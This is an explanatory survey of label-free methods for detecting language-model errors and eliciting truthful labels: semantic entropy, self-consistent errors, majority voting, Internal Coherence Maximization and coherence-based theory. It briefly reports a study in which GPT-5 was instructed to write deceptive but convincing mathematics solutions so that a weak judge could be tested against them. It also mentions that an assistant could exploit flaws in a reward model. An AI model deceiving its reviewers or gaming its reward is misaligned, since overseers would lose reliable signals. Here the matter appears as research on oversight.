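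Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with public weights on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on labelled right and wrong answers, and the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true averaged 0.70. The models are long out of date, but later studies still use semantic entropy as a baseline.

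Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may simply cover different topics. A program split each biography into single claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered those questions, and the method measured how closely the new answers agreed with the original claim.

The method worked well on a biomedical question about what the protein STARD10 does. Across samples, a model gave four different answers: that it regulates a growth pathway, the cell's skeleton, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, or fat metabolism. The entropy was high, and the answer the model had given was wrong. The method can also raise false alarms. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked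 doubtful.

The method can't detect a falsehood that the model has learned and repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just like ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation. Because their tests still counted these errors, they took the method's good overall score as a sign that most mistakes by the models of that time were arbitrary.

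### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes that semantic entropy misses, which they call self-consistent errors. They used science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each question, they generated one answer with randomness switched off and 15 with it on. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

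They then built two test sets, one in which every wrong answer was a repeated error and one in which every wrong answer was a varied error, each with the same number of right answers for comparison. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy.

| Model | SciQ, varied errors | SciQ, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varied errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
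| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Repeated sampling was almost bound to score poorly on repeated errors. It detects errors by their variation, and Tan and colleagues selected these errors because they didn't vary. A score below 0.5 is also unsurprising, since some right answers vary a little and so look more suspicious than the errors. Methods without repeated sampling struggled too, which is more informative. When Llama-3.1-8B rated the truth of its own SciQ answers, the AUROC fell from 0.76 on varied errors to 0.63 on repeated ones. Truth probes trained on labelled answers did better but also lost accuracy.

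Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varied errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A detector based on agreement can therefore get worse as models improve. For example, a small model might make 300 varied errors and 100 repeated ones, while a larger model makes 50 varied errors and 100 repeated ones. With Llama's SciQ figures and the same right answers for both models, the AUROC over all errors would fall from 0.78 to 0.60, even though the larger model makes less than half as many mistakes.

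Recent models seem to fit this pattern. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded financial questions without changing their meaning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten correctly. In 60% of the errors, at least 80% of the answers across the rewordings agreed, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

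Making the sampling more random doesn't solve the problem. The usual method is to raise the temperature, which makes less probable words more likely to appear. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 and found that a model's most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. Their questions each had two possible answers and covered reading and general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. No way of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than a single sample.

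### Why recall errors repeat

To answer a recall question, a model must have stored the fact and be able to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separated these two conditions and found that reasoning before answering helps mainly with retrieval. When models had stored a fact but couldn't produce it directly, reasoning recovered it 40–65% of the time, compared with less than 20% for facts they had not stored.

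If a model simply lacks a fact, its guesses should vary across samples, which semantic entropy can detect. For an error to repeat, something must make the model favor one wrong answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause could be common misconceptions in the training text or biases from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but they tested neither.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found one way later training can do this. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and reinforcement learning usually rewards them only for the final answer. Suppose a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes that back, and then correctly answers a geography question with "Mount Everest". The reward makes the whole text more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

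Researchers trained six models with public weights on TriviaQA and on questions about a collection of stories and articles. They extracted false claims from attempts with correct final answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the claim as one option. They compared how often the model chose that claim before and after the update that rewarded it. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with only 0.17 points for false claims that the models made about questions outside the training set.

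It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the claim. The effect was strongest on hard questions, possibly because training reinforces each of the few correct attempts at a hard question more strongly. After the update, models also rejected the false claims less often, picking "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was the right choice. The false claims did not fade after a second pass through the training data.

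An increase of five points is small for any single claim, but between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, so the effect could apply to many claims. The rewards here depended on correct final answers, so even a perfect answer key doesn't prevent the effect. However, Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a claim from a list is different from volunteering it sixteen times in a row. The models also became more likely to write the false claims, but nobody has shown that these claims become self-consistent errors. This kind of long-reasoning training also can't be the only source of repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues found them in models that had not gone through it.

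### The same model with reasoning on and off

Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning made their mistakes less scattered, although it might be expected to scatter them more if it offers several routes to an answer. This design isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, since those usually differ in size and training data too. The experiment collected eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, using two Qwen3 models in both modes and four other models for comparison, for a total of 74,944 answers.

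The main measure was the collision index, an estimate of the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a question are the same. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose six of eight answers are wrong, and of those six, four are 12, one is 15 and one is 20. Then C is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if they all differed. The average includes only questions with at least two wrong answers.

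Althoubi also counted the questions on which fewer than half of the model's answers were right. On these questions, a vote among the answers might pick a wrong one, which almost never happens on the others.

| Test and model | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Questions in doubt, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.8% → 3.0% |
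| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 38.8% → 27.3% |

A model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and those it still misses may be the kind that tend to produce the same wrong answer each time. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which each mode gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. On MATH-500, only about 20 questions per model qualified, too few to rule out chance for either model. The evidence from GPQA-Diamond is stronger because 94 questions qualified for the smaller model and 77 for the larger.

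The two effects roughly cancel for voting. On MATH-500, a vote among eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap between single-answer accuracy and a perfect score, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning made self-agreement somewhat worse at detecting errors. Across the other four benchmarks, the AUROC of self-agreement fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model when reasoning was on, although the direction of the change varied between benchmarks.

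Althoubi tested whether giving more weight to answers that seem more confident improves on a plain majority vote. The test covered seven weighting schemes, based on signals such as the length of the reasoning and the probability of the answer's words, across eight model settings and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain vote. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. In the 8B model, a high probability on the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on.

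### High agreement on wrong science answers

GPQA-Diamond is a hard test for repeated sampling because its authors wrote the wrong options to be plausible. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding (2026) analyzed results from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. In 77% of the GPQA-Diamond results for GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the samples chose the same option, and that option was wrong 48% of the time.

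The smaller GPT-4.1-mini repeated its own answers less often, was slightly more accurate, and was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement results. In a separate comparison, when participants told it to reason step by step, the error rate among high-agreement results fell from 39% to 28%. This is compatible with Althoubi's finding, because reasoning can make wrong answers coincide more often and still make a unanimous answer more trustworthy, if it also produces enough correct unanimous answers.

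The 48% figure is somewhat uncertain because nobody recorded which version of GPT-4.1 the participants used, and a few of the test's own answers appear to be wrong or ambiguous. In a smaller run with a known version, GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini's but no more accurate. In an exploratory check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement across its answers on 88% of the questions, and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were less consistent, and its error rate at high agreement was 20%.

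Bahuguna measured how voting affected each question, using 64 answers to each of the 198 questions from each of two small models. Voting made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate on 56.6% of the questions and Llama-3-8B less accurate on 65.7%. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A few large gains can outweigh many modest losses, which occur on questions where a wrong option is the model's most common answer.

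Accepting the majority answer only when agreement is high would still have let through many errors with both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the majority answer was right on 52.5% of the questions with at least 75% agreement, which is well above the model's average but leaves nearly half wrong. For Llama-3-8B, the figure was 28.6%, slightly below the 30.4% on questions with the least agreement. This reversal may be noise, because the high-agreement group had only 35 questions and the model was barely better than guessing overall.

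Bahuguna does not explain why agreement failed as a check. Neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model, so Althoubi's explanation, that reasoning concentrates the errors, can't fully account for it. In Althoubi's data, wrong answers to GPQA-Diamond coincided 61–72% of the time even in models that weren't using a reasoning mode. By the two-source formula, agreement counts against an answer when that rate is higher than r / (1 − r), where r is the chance that a single answer is right. This threshold is 0.38 for Llama-3-8B, so the formula would predict its poor result if its errors coincide as often as in those models. On the same assumption, the formula would also predict a poor result for Qwen2.5-7B, whose threshold is 0.52, but that model's high-agreement answers were better than average. The formula treats all questions as equally hard, so it will not fit a model that answers some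 questions reliably and repeats the same wrong answer on others.

The model's confidence in its final answer doesn't help pick out the right sample either. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an answer that differed from its own majority answer, it still typically assigned that option at least 780 million times the probability of the next most likely one. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the preceding text has already settled the answer by then, so the probability of the last word is weak evidence of whether the text was right.

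### Answer format and subject

The fewer wrong answers a question allows, the more often errors match by chance. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, the table compares the collision index with the match rate expected if errors were spread evenly.

| Test | Answer format | Index if errors spread evenly | Measured index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | four options | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro | ten options | 0.11 | 0.60 |
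| MATH-500 | open | near 0 | 0.38 |
| AIME | open, whole numbers | 0.001 | 0.14 |

The two multiple-choice tests have the highest rates, as their format would suggest. But going from four options to ten barely lowers the index, so the number of options matters less than how many of them the model is likely to choose. Difficulty also matters. MATH-500 and AIME are both open mathematics tests, but errors coincide much less on AIME, which is harder. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found the same difference in other models. When the most common answer to a question was wrong, it made up 65–87% of wrong answers on a broader set of MATH problems and 20–63% on AIME.

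Multiple choice can also produce agreement unrelated to the subject. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still matched more often than expected by chance. Ding tested for a similar effect in real questions by shuffling the options of 48 GPQA-Diamond items. The majority answer kept the same content in all arrangements on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. A model's samples can therefore agree on a letter even when the content it chooses depends on the order of the options. Shuffling the options between samples would remove some of this false agreement without requiring an answer key.

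Lucky guesses limit multiple-choice tests in another way. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, where each guess has a chance g of being right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)g. A perfect detector could rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it couldn't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi shows that its AUROC could be at most

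[K + ½(1 − K)g] / a.

Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, got 38.6% of its GPQA-Diamond answers right, which implies that it knew 18% of the answers and that more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Those guesses limit the best possible AUROC to 0.73, so self-agreement's 0.61 is less poor than it looks. Comparing AUROCs from multiple-choice and open tests without correcting for lucky guesses makes agreement look worse on the multiple-choice subject than it is.

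Repeated sampling sometimes detects wrong answers better on recall questions than on reasoning questions. Self-agreement reached an AUROC of 0.92–0.96 on MATH-500 for the Qwen3 models but only 0.74–0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, where many questions also require reasoning. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 on open questions that were mostly factual, and over 0.9 on trivia errors that varied between samples. These figures are only roughly comparable because the models differ. Still, an open trivia question on which the model is guessing can be easier to check than a chemistry problem with one very tempting wrong option.

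The effects of subject and format are hard to separate in this evidence, because all of Althoubi's open tests are in mathematics and both multiple-choice tests cover science or general knowledge. In Bahuguna's results, the format is the same throughout, and voting with Qwen2.5-7B did harm on 67% of chemistry questions, 50% of physics questions and 37% of biology questions. This suggests that subject has some effect of its own, though there were only 19 biology questions. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving the same model the same science questions with and without answer options.

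## Labels that predict one another: mathematics, common misconceptions and helpfulness

Repeated sampling checks one question at a time, so it misses any error that a model makes every time. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, labels a set of claims together and searches for labels that fit one another. If a model misjudges one solution to a mathematics problem, it may still judge enough of the others correctly to correct the mistake.

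ICM uses a base model, which is trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The model reads a claim followed by "I think this Claim is" and assigns a probability to "True" and to "False", without first reasoning step by step.

### The score

The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σ log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled claims),

where D is the labelled set, x_i is one of its claims and y_i is that claim's label. To compute each term, ICM puts the other claims and their labels into the prompt as examples and reads off the probability of the remaining label. The sum would be zero if the model were certain of every label, and it becomes more negative as labels become more surprising.

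The second part, I(D), counts contradictions between labels. Besides the rule about different answers to one mathematics problem, ICM has one for comparisons, that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
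2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (the small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The right labels are false, true, false, true. Suppose a model gives each label a probability of 90% when shown the other three. P(D) is then 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If all four claims are labelled "true" instead, the model may well give each label a higher probability, say 95%, because the other three are also "true". P(D) is then 4 × ln 0.95, or −0.21, so a score based on predictability alone would rank "everything is true" above the right answer.

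Even with the penalty, the all-true labels still score higher in this example, at −14.3 against −21.1 for the right labels. The two contradictory pairs add four to I(D), because the formula counts each pair in both orders, but at α = 50 one point of penalty offsets only 0.02 of predictability. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly.

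If exactly one claim in each pair must be true, four labellings remain. Two of them don't follow a single concept, so their labels are hard to predict from one another. The other two are the correct labelling and its reverse, which always marks the more harmful option as more harmless. The reverse is just as consistent, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The rule is weaker in mathematics, because two different answers can both be wrong, so labelling every answer false creates no contradiction.

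### The search

A set of 2,560 claims has 2^2560 possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM therefore starts with eight random labels and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that share a rule with a labelled one get a much higher chance, for example 100 times the usual weight.
2. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of all the others.
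3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and declines.

The fourth step comes from simulated annealing, an optimization method that accepts some changes that lower the score early on to avoid getting stuck. A change that lowers P(D) by 0.1 lowers the score by 5 if it adds no contradictions. ICM would keep that change 61% of the time at the first iteration, 6% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth.

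Starting the search with eight random labels is a compromise. With no initial labels the model performs near chance, and with random labels on every claim the search often gets stuck. The search can revisit claims, which limits the damage from a bad start. When all eight initial labels were deliberately wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately. The search took an average of two to four steps per claim.

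### Results by subject

Wen and colleagues then used the finished labels either to train the base model further (fine-tuning) or as examples in its prompt. They scored the model on new claims in four tasks. In GSM8K, a solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its final answer were right. TruthfulQA contains answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the task is to identify which of two replies to a user most of four raters found more helpful and harmless. The last task is to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman.

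The table shows the percentage of correct labels. The Llama model for GSM8K had 8 billion parameters, and the one for the other tasks had 70 billion. The reference labels are gold labels, except on Alpaca, where each came from one human annotator.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
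| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | not reported |

On Alpaca, ICM beat single human ratings at predicting the majority of four. One plausible reason is that a single rater has quirks, while a model trained on the writing of millions can better predict what people usually prefer. Still, 68% accuracy is not high when guessing gives 50%. The consistency rule was also essential on Alpaca. Without it, the search nearly always gave every claim the same label, which rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

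The gender task comes closest to a question that people can't grade. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on a sample of test pairs, while ICM scored about 80%. The gold labels existed only because the bloggers had stated their gender. The annotators' labels never contradicted one another logically, but only 53.8% of their labels on the training pairs were correct.

Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some gold labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, and the model did worse with these than with ICM's labels. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments on majority voting, by contrast, random errors were the harmless kind. The difference may be that ICM's errors match what the model would already predict, so they don't mislead it about the task. That helps accuracy, but it also means that the errors don't stand out from the correct labels.

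The team also tested ICM with the reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The sun rule is simple, so a model could probably predict the remaining labels once most of them followed it, but labels based on rhyme or imagery could be just as predictable.

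### Training an assistant without human labels

The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, where many of the team work. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to whether "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". A reward model trained on these labels then scored an assistant's replies, and the scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

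The replies were too long to fit thousands in one prompt, so the team instead divided the pairs into several parts. They trained a model on all but one part, used it to relabel that part, and repeated this for each of the other parts. Where labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident of and changed the rest to agree.

After 250,000 training attempts, the two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat. However, the grader was another reward model, the production-grade one for Claude 4 Opus, so the chat result shows that the replies scored higher with that model and may not show that people would prefer them.

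This is some evidence that ICM labels can remain useful as a training target. Unlike majority-vote pseudo-labels, they stay fixed while the assistant trains, so it can't raise its reward by changing them. It could still learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, and a longer training run might reveal this.

The weakness in mathematics is relative to good human labels, so it does not contradict the large gains from majority voting. People can check a proof or a program, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality for such tasks. On hard chat and mathematics questions, most of the reward models scored near chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet model with 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

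Using a stronger model also improved results more with human labels than with ICM. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the project's first version, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that a smaller assistant trained with ICM, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, beat its human-supervised counterpart. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM reward model did worse on average than the human-supervised one when both had 5,000 pairs, and did better only when the human-supervised model had 512.

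### Moral judgments and group opinions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral claims with four base models. On everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, it labelled at least 81% in line with crowd opinion for every model. On a second test, ETHICS, accuracy was highest for commonsense morality and lowest for utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant:

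| Model | Commonsense, before → with ICM | Utilitarian, before → with ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

The paper attributes the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. A simpler explanation is that some comparisons are close. One compares an afternoon of hide-and-seek that makes a little brother giggle with one that tires him out enough to nap. The questions are not really contested, though, because ETHICS excludes items on which annotators disagreed. The results show that ICM can recover conventional moral opinion.

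A third test is harder to interpret. It combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and counted an error whenever a model failed to affirm a group's right. The error rate was 12.0% for base models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% with ICM. But a method that marked every claim true would make no errors, and mutual predictability tends to favor uniform labels. Some of the claims also say that a group has a right today, rather than that it should, so "false" could be accurate for some countries.

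Questions of value become easier to score when they ask what a particular group thinks. Pei (2026), in *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to write examples of a group's views, then used those examples to predict the group's other answers. On the survey-based test OpinionQA, the predictions were 81.9% accurate with ICM examples and 81.0% accurate with gold-label examples. On a second test, the figures were 77.4% and 78.0%. The predictions can be checked against what the group prefers, which doesn't depend on the model, but this doesn't show whether the group is right.

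### How much simpler methods achieve

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of ICM's original authors, tested which parts of ICM account for its success. They compared a base model given no examples with the same model given gold-label examples, and measured how much of the gap between them each simpler method closed.

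Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap. On Alpaca, one example with a random label gave results within a point of those from gold-label examples. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so they must help by showing the model the kind of task and how to answer. Formatting caused part of the gap. The original prompts ended with a space, after which a Llama model tends to predict a number, and removing the space improved the results.

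Random labels sometimes fell short of gold labels, reaching about 61% on GSM8K compared with 68%. To close the rest of the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the model first labels some claims with no examples. Eight of those labels then serve as examples for a second batch, and labels from that batch serve as examples for the next. Bootstrapping with a consistency rule closed 83–100% of the gap for prompting and 91–99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuning.

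Matching gold labels on these tests is therefore easy, and ICM's elaborate search may add little. The search is also slow, because each step recomputes the probability of every label assigned so far. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues, who used bootstrapping to test distracting features, note that it needs less computation than ICM and is about as accurate.

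The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues describe a consistency rule that two different answers can't both be true, which needs no gold labels. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually used required answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label if their gold labels matched and opposite predicted labels if they didn't.

One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong according to the test, so the rule required all four to have the same label. A model that has learned that Rome is a capital can then mark Saint Petersburg false without having learned anything about that city. The four answers also contradict one another, so "all true" is easier to reject.

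Wen and colleagues found their results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels. That check would not have revealed this leak if the grouping was still in the file. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, because removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA result only moderately worse. But the 90.9% figure is not fully label-free, and of the four main results, it is the most relevant to recall questions.

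Training set size also matters. The original experiments used about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, gold-label training improved by roughly ten points, but the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once before training prevented collapse, but the extra examples still didn't help. This is probably because the model can learn something new from a large set of gold labels, while its own labels can only bring out what it already knows. Nobody has run ICM itself at this scale.

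Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM with its official code, even though the original team confirmed their settings. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. On the gender task, they peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers reported similar trouble to them. As with majority voting, they would have needed gold labels to know when accuracy had peaked and stop there.

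The finding that models are better than people at guessing an author's gender seems better supported than the claim that ICM is needed to reveal it. In the replication, a base model scored about 75% with no examples and 78% with gold-label examples.

### Why coherent labels can be accurate

Qiu and colleagues argue that ICM and its relatives all search, at least approximately, for the set of answers that a pretrained model can compress the most. They define the coherence of a set of answers a_1, a_2, a_3 and so on as

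χ = log₂ p(a_1) + log₂ p(a_2 | a_1) + log₂ p(a_3 | a_1, a_2) + …

χ is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set of answers. An efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so −χ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the answers under that model. Pretraining supplies the supervision by determining which sets of answers have short descriptions.

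In their example, a model estimates that 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use mayonnaise and divide evenly among four combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on a burger, 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, because it takes 1.7 bits to describe, compared with 2.5 for mustard and ketchup.

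The most coherent set of answers does not always have the highest expected accuracy per question, and nearly all these experiments score a method by its accuracy per question. In the example, if the model's beliefs are accurate, answering "mayonnaise" twice has the best chance of getting both answers right, but it gets only 0.6 answers right on average, while answering "mustard" and "ketchup" gets 0.7.

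ICM differs slightly from this definition because it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. The two objectives are nearly the same once a prompt contains so many examples that adding more barely changes the predictions. Bootstrapping also approximates the definition. A debate in which two copies of a model keep revising their arguments in response to each other fits it exactly, with only two answers. Qiu and colleagues also compare the process to reflective equilibrium, philosophers' term for adjusting principles and judgments until they agree.

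### What the theorem proves

The paper's main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns a learner with N gold labels and unlimited unlabelled questions. The learner picks the set of answers with the best balance between accuracy on the labelled questions and a short description under some prior, which here means a model's initial expectations. The theorem gives a level of accuracy that the learner will reach except with a small probability δ. If L stands for log₂(1/δ), that level is approximately

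A − √(2L/N) − B√(2/(NL)).

To define A and B, imagine drawing sets of answers from the process that generates the true ones. A is their average accuracy, and B is their average description length in bits under the prior. A prior close to that process makes B small, which is why Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best prior available. (The published formula has a sign error in a term that doesn't depend on the prior, so this conclusion stands.)

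The proof assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample and that L is much larger than B, so δ must be extremely small. Using a language model to measure description length also requires assuming that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is only roughly true.

Under these assumptions, the guarantee is weak in practice. If B is 100 bits, L is 1,000 and there are 200,000 gold labels, the second term lowers the guaranteed accuracy by ten percentage points and the third lowers it by one, so even a perfect prior would raise it by only one point. With 2,000 gold labels, the second term alone is 100 points and the theorem guarantees nothing. The prior's effect is small by assumption, because the ratio of the third term to the second is B/L. Qiu and colleagues warn that a method with a good worst-case bound isn't necessarily the best in typical cases, and they did not compare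 their method with alternatives.

ICM also has no gold labels to balance against description length. The paper conjectures that a pretrained model has, in effect, already learned from labelled examples, so answers coherent with the model tend to fit those examples too. The argument is heuristic and works only if the number of unlabelled questions is in proportion to the amount of relevant material in the pretraining data.

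### Experiments on coherence

Qiu and colleagues used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to judge GPT-5's solutions to difficult applied mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote some solutions honestly and others under an instruction to be "incorrect but convincing". When the small model read the solutions one at a time, it assigned higher probability to the deceptive ones. The researchers then took sets of about five solutions on related topics and measured how much more probable the solutions became when the model read them together. The increase was larger for the honest sets.

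A weak judge can thus get useful information by comparing answers that it can't evaluate individually. But GPT-5 was following an instruction to deceive and had not been trained against this check. The paper suggests that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful, which is a much stronger claim than comparing five solutions at a time can establish.

A second experiment tried to improve a one-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K math problems. In each of 40 rounds, the method kept some of the model's current answers to 100 questions as examples, and the model answered the remaining questions again. Accuracy on 200 separate questions rose from about 30% to 38–40%. The model's developer reports 44.4% under different conditions, so the procedure may have brought out ability the model already had, much as random labels do. Early versions of the procedure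 sometimes collapsed, and the team stabilized them by generating half of the new answers with the original prompt.

The third experiment compared priors by measuring how well coherence agreed with eight chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. As the model supplying the prior got larger, agreement improved most when it was a base model and least when it had been trained to please users. This fits the theory, but eight chatbots is a small sample, and popularity with users is a rough measure of truth.

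### When the theory predicts failure

According to Qiu and colleagues, the true answers must have a shorter description than a typical set of answers drawn from the model, but they need not be the model's most likely answer to every question. If the true answers don't meet this condition, the search may settle on false answers that are consistent with one another. This could happen in a subject where most writers repeat the same mistake, because each false answer then makes the next one easier to predict.

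Qiu and colleagues discuss a version of this worry about conspiracy theories. They reply that most coherent falsehoods conflict with the rest of what a pretrained model has read. This is reasonable for a theory that contradicts physics or well-known history. It helps less with an isolated error, such as a wrong date that every source copied from the same book, because little else depends on the date.

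A second danger arises when the unlabelled questions come from a narrow field that pretraining barely covered. They can then outweigh what little the model knows about the field, and the paper's theory puts no limit on how much accuracy could fall. Adding more questions from the same field would make this worse. The simple methods did not benefit from 30,000 examples, which is consistent with this prediction, although those examples came from familiar subjects.

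Pushing coherence too far can also do harm when the model knows the subject well. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and had it revise its answers over 2,048 rounds. The answers grew steadily more alike, and the science answers took on the tone of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis eventually invited the reader to explore the "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The team chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly. They measured only style, so the experiment doesn't show that the science became less accurate.

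No experiment has yet tested the first prediction in a subject where the model's sources are mostly wrong. TruthfulQA comes closest, but many of its misconceptions are so well known that pretraining text also contains the corrections. The leak through its consistency rule also makes its result hard to interpret.

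## Reading truth from a model's internal activations

ICM and majority voting both use a model's answers or the probabilities it gives to labels. A truth probe uses the model's internal activations. If a model repeats a popular mistake but its activations still separate the mistake from the truth, a probe could catch an error that repeated sampling can't.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe from Yes/No pairs alone. For a pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", CCS records the model's activations at the last token of each text.

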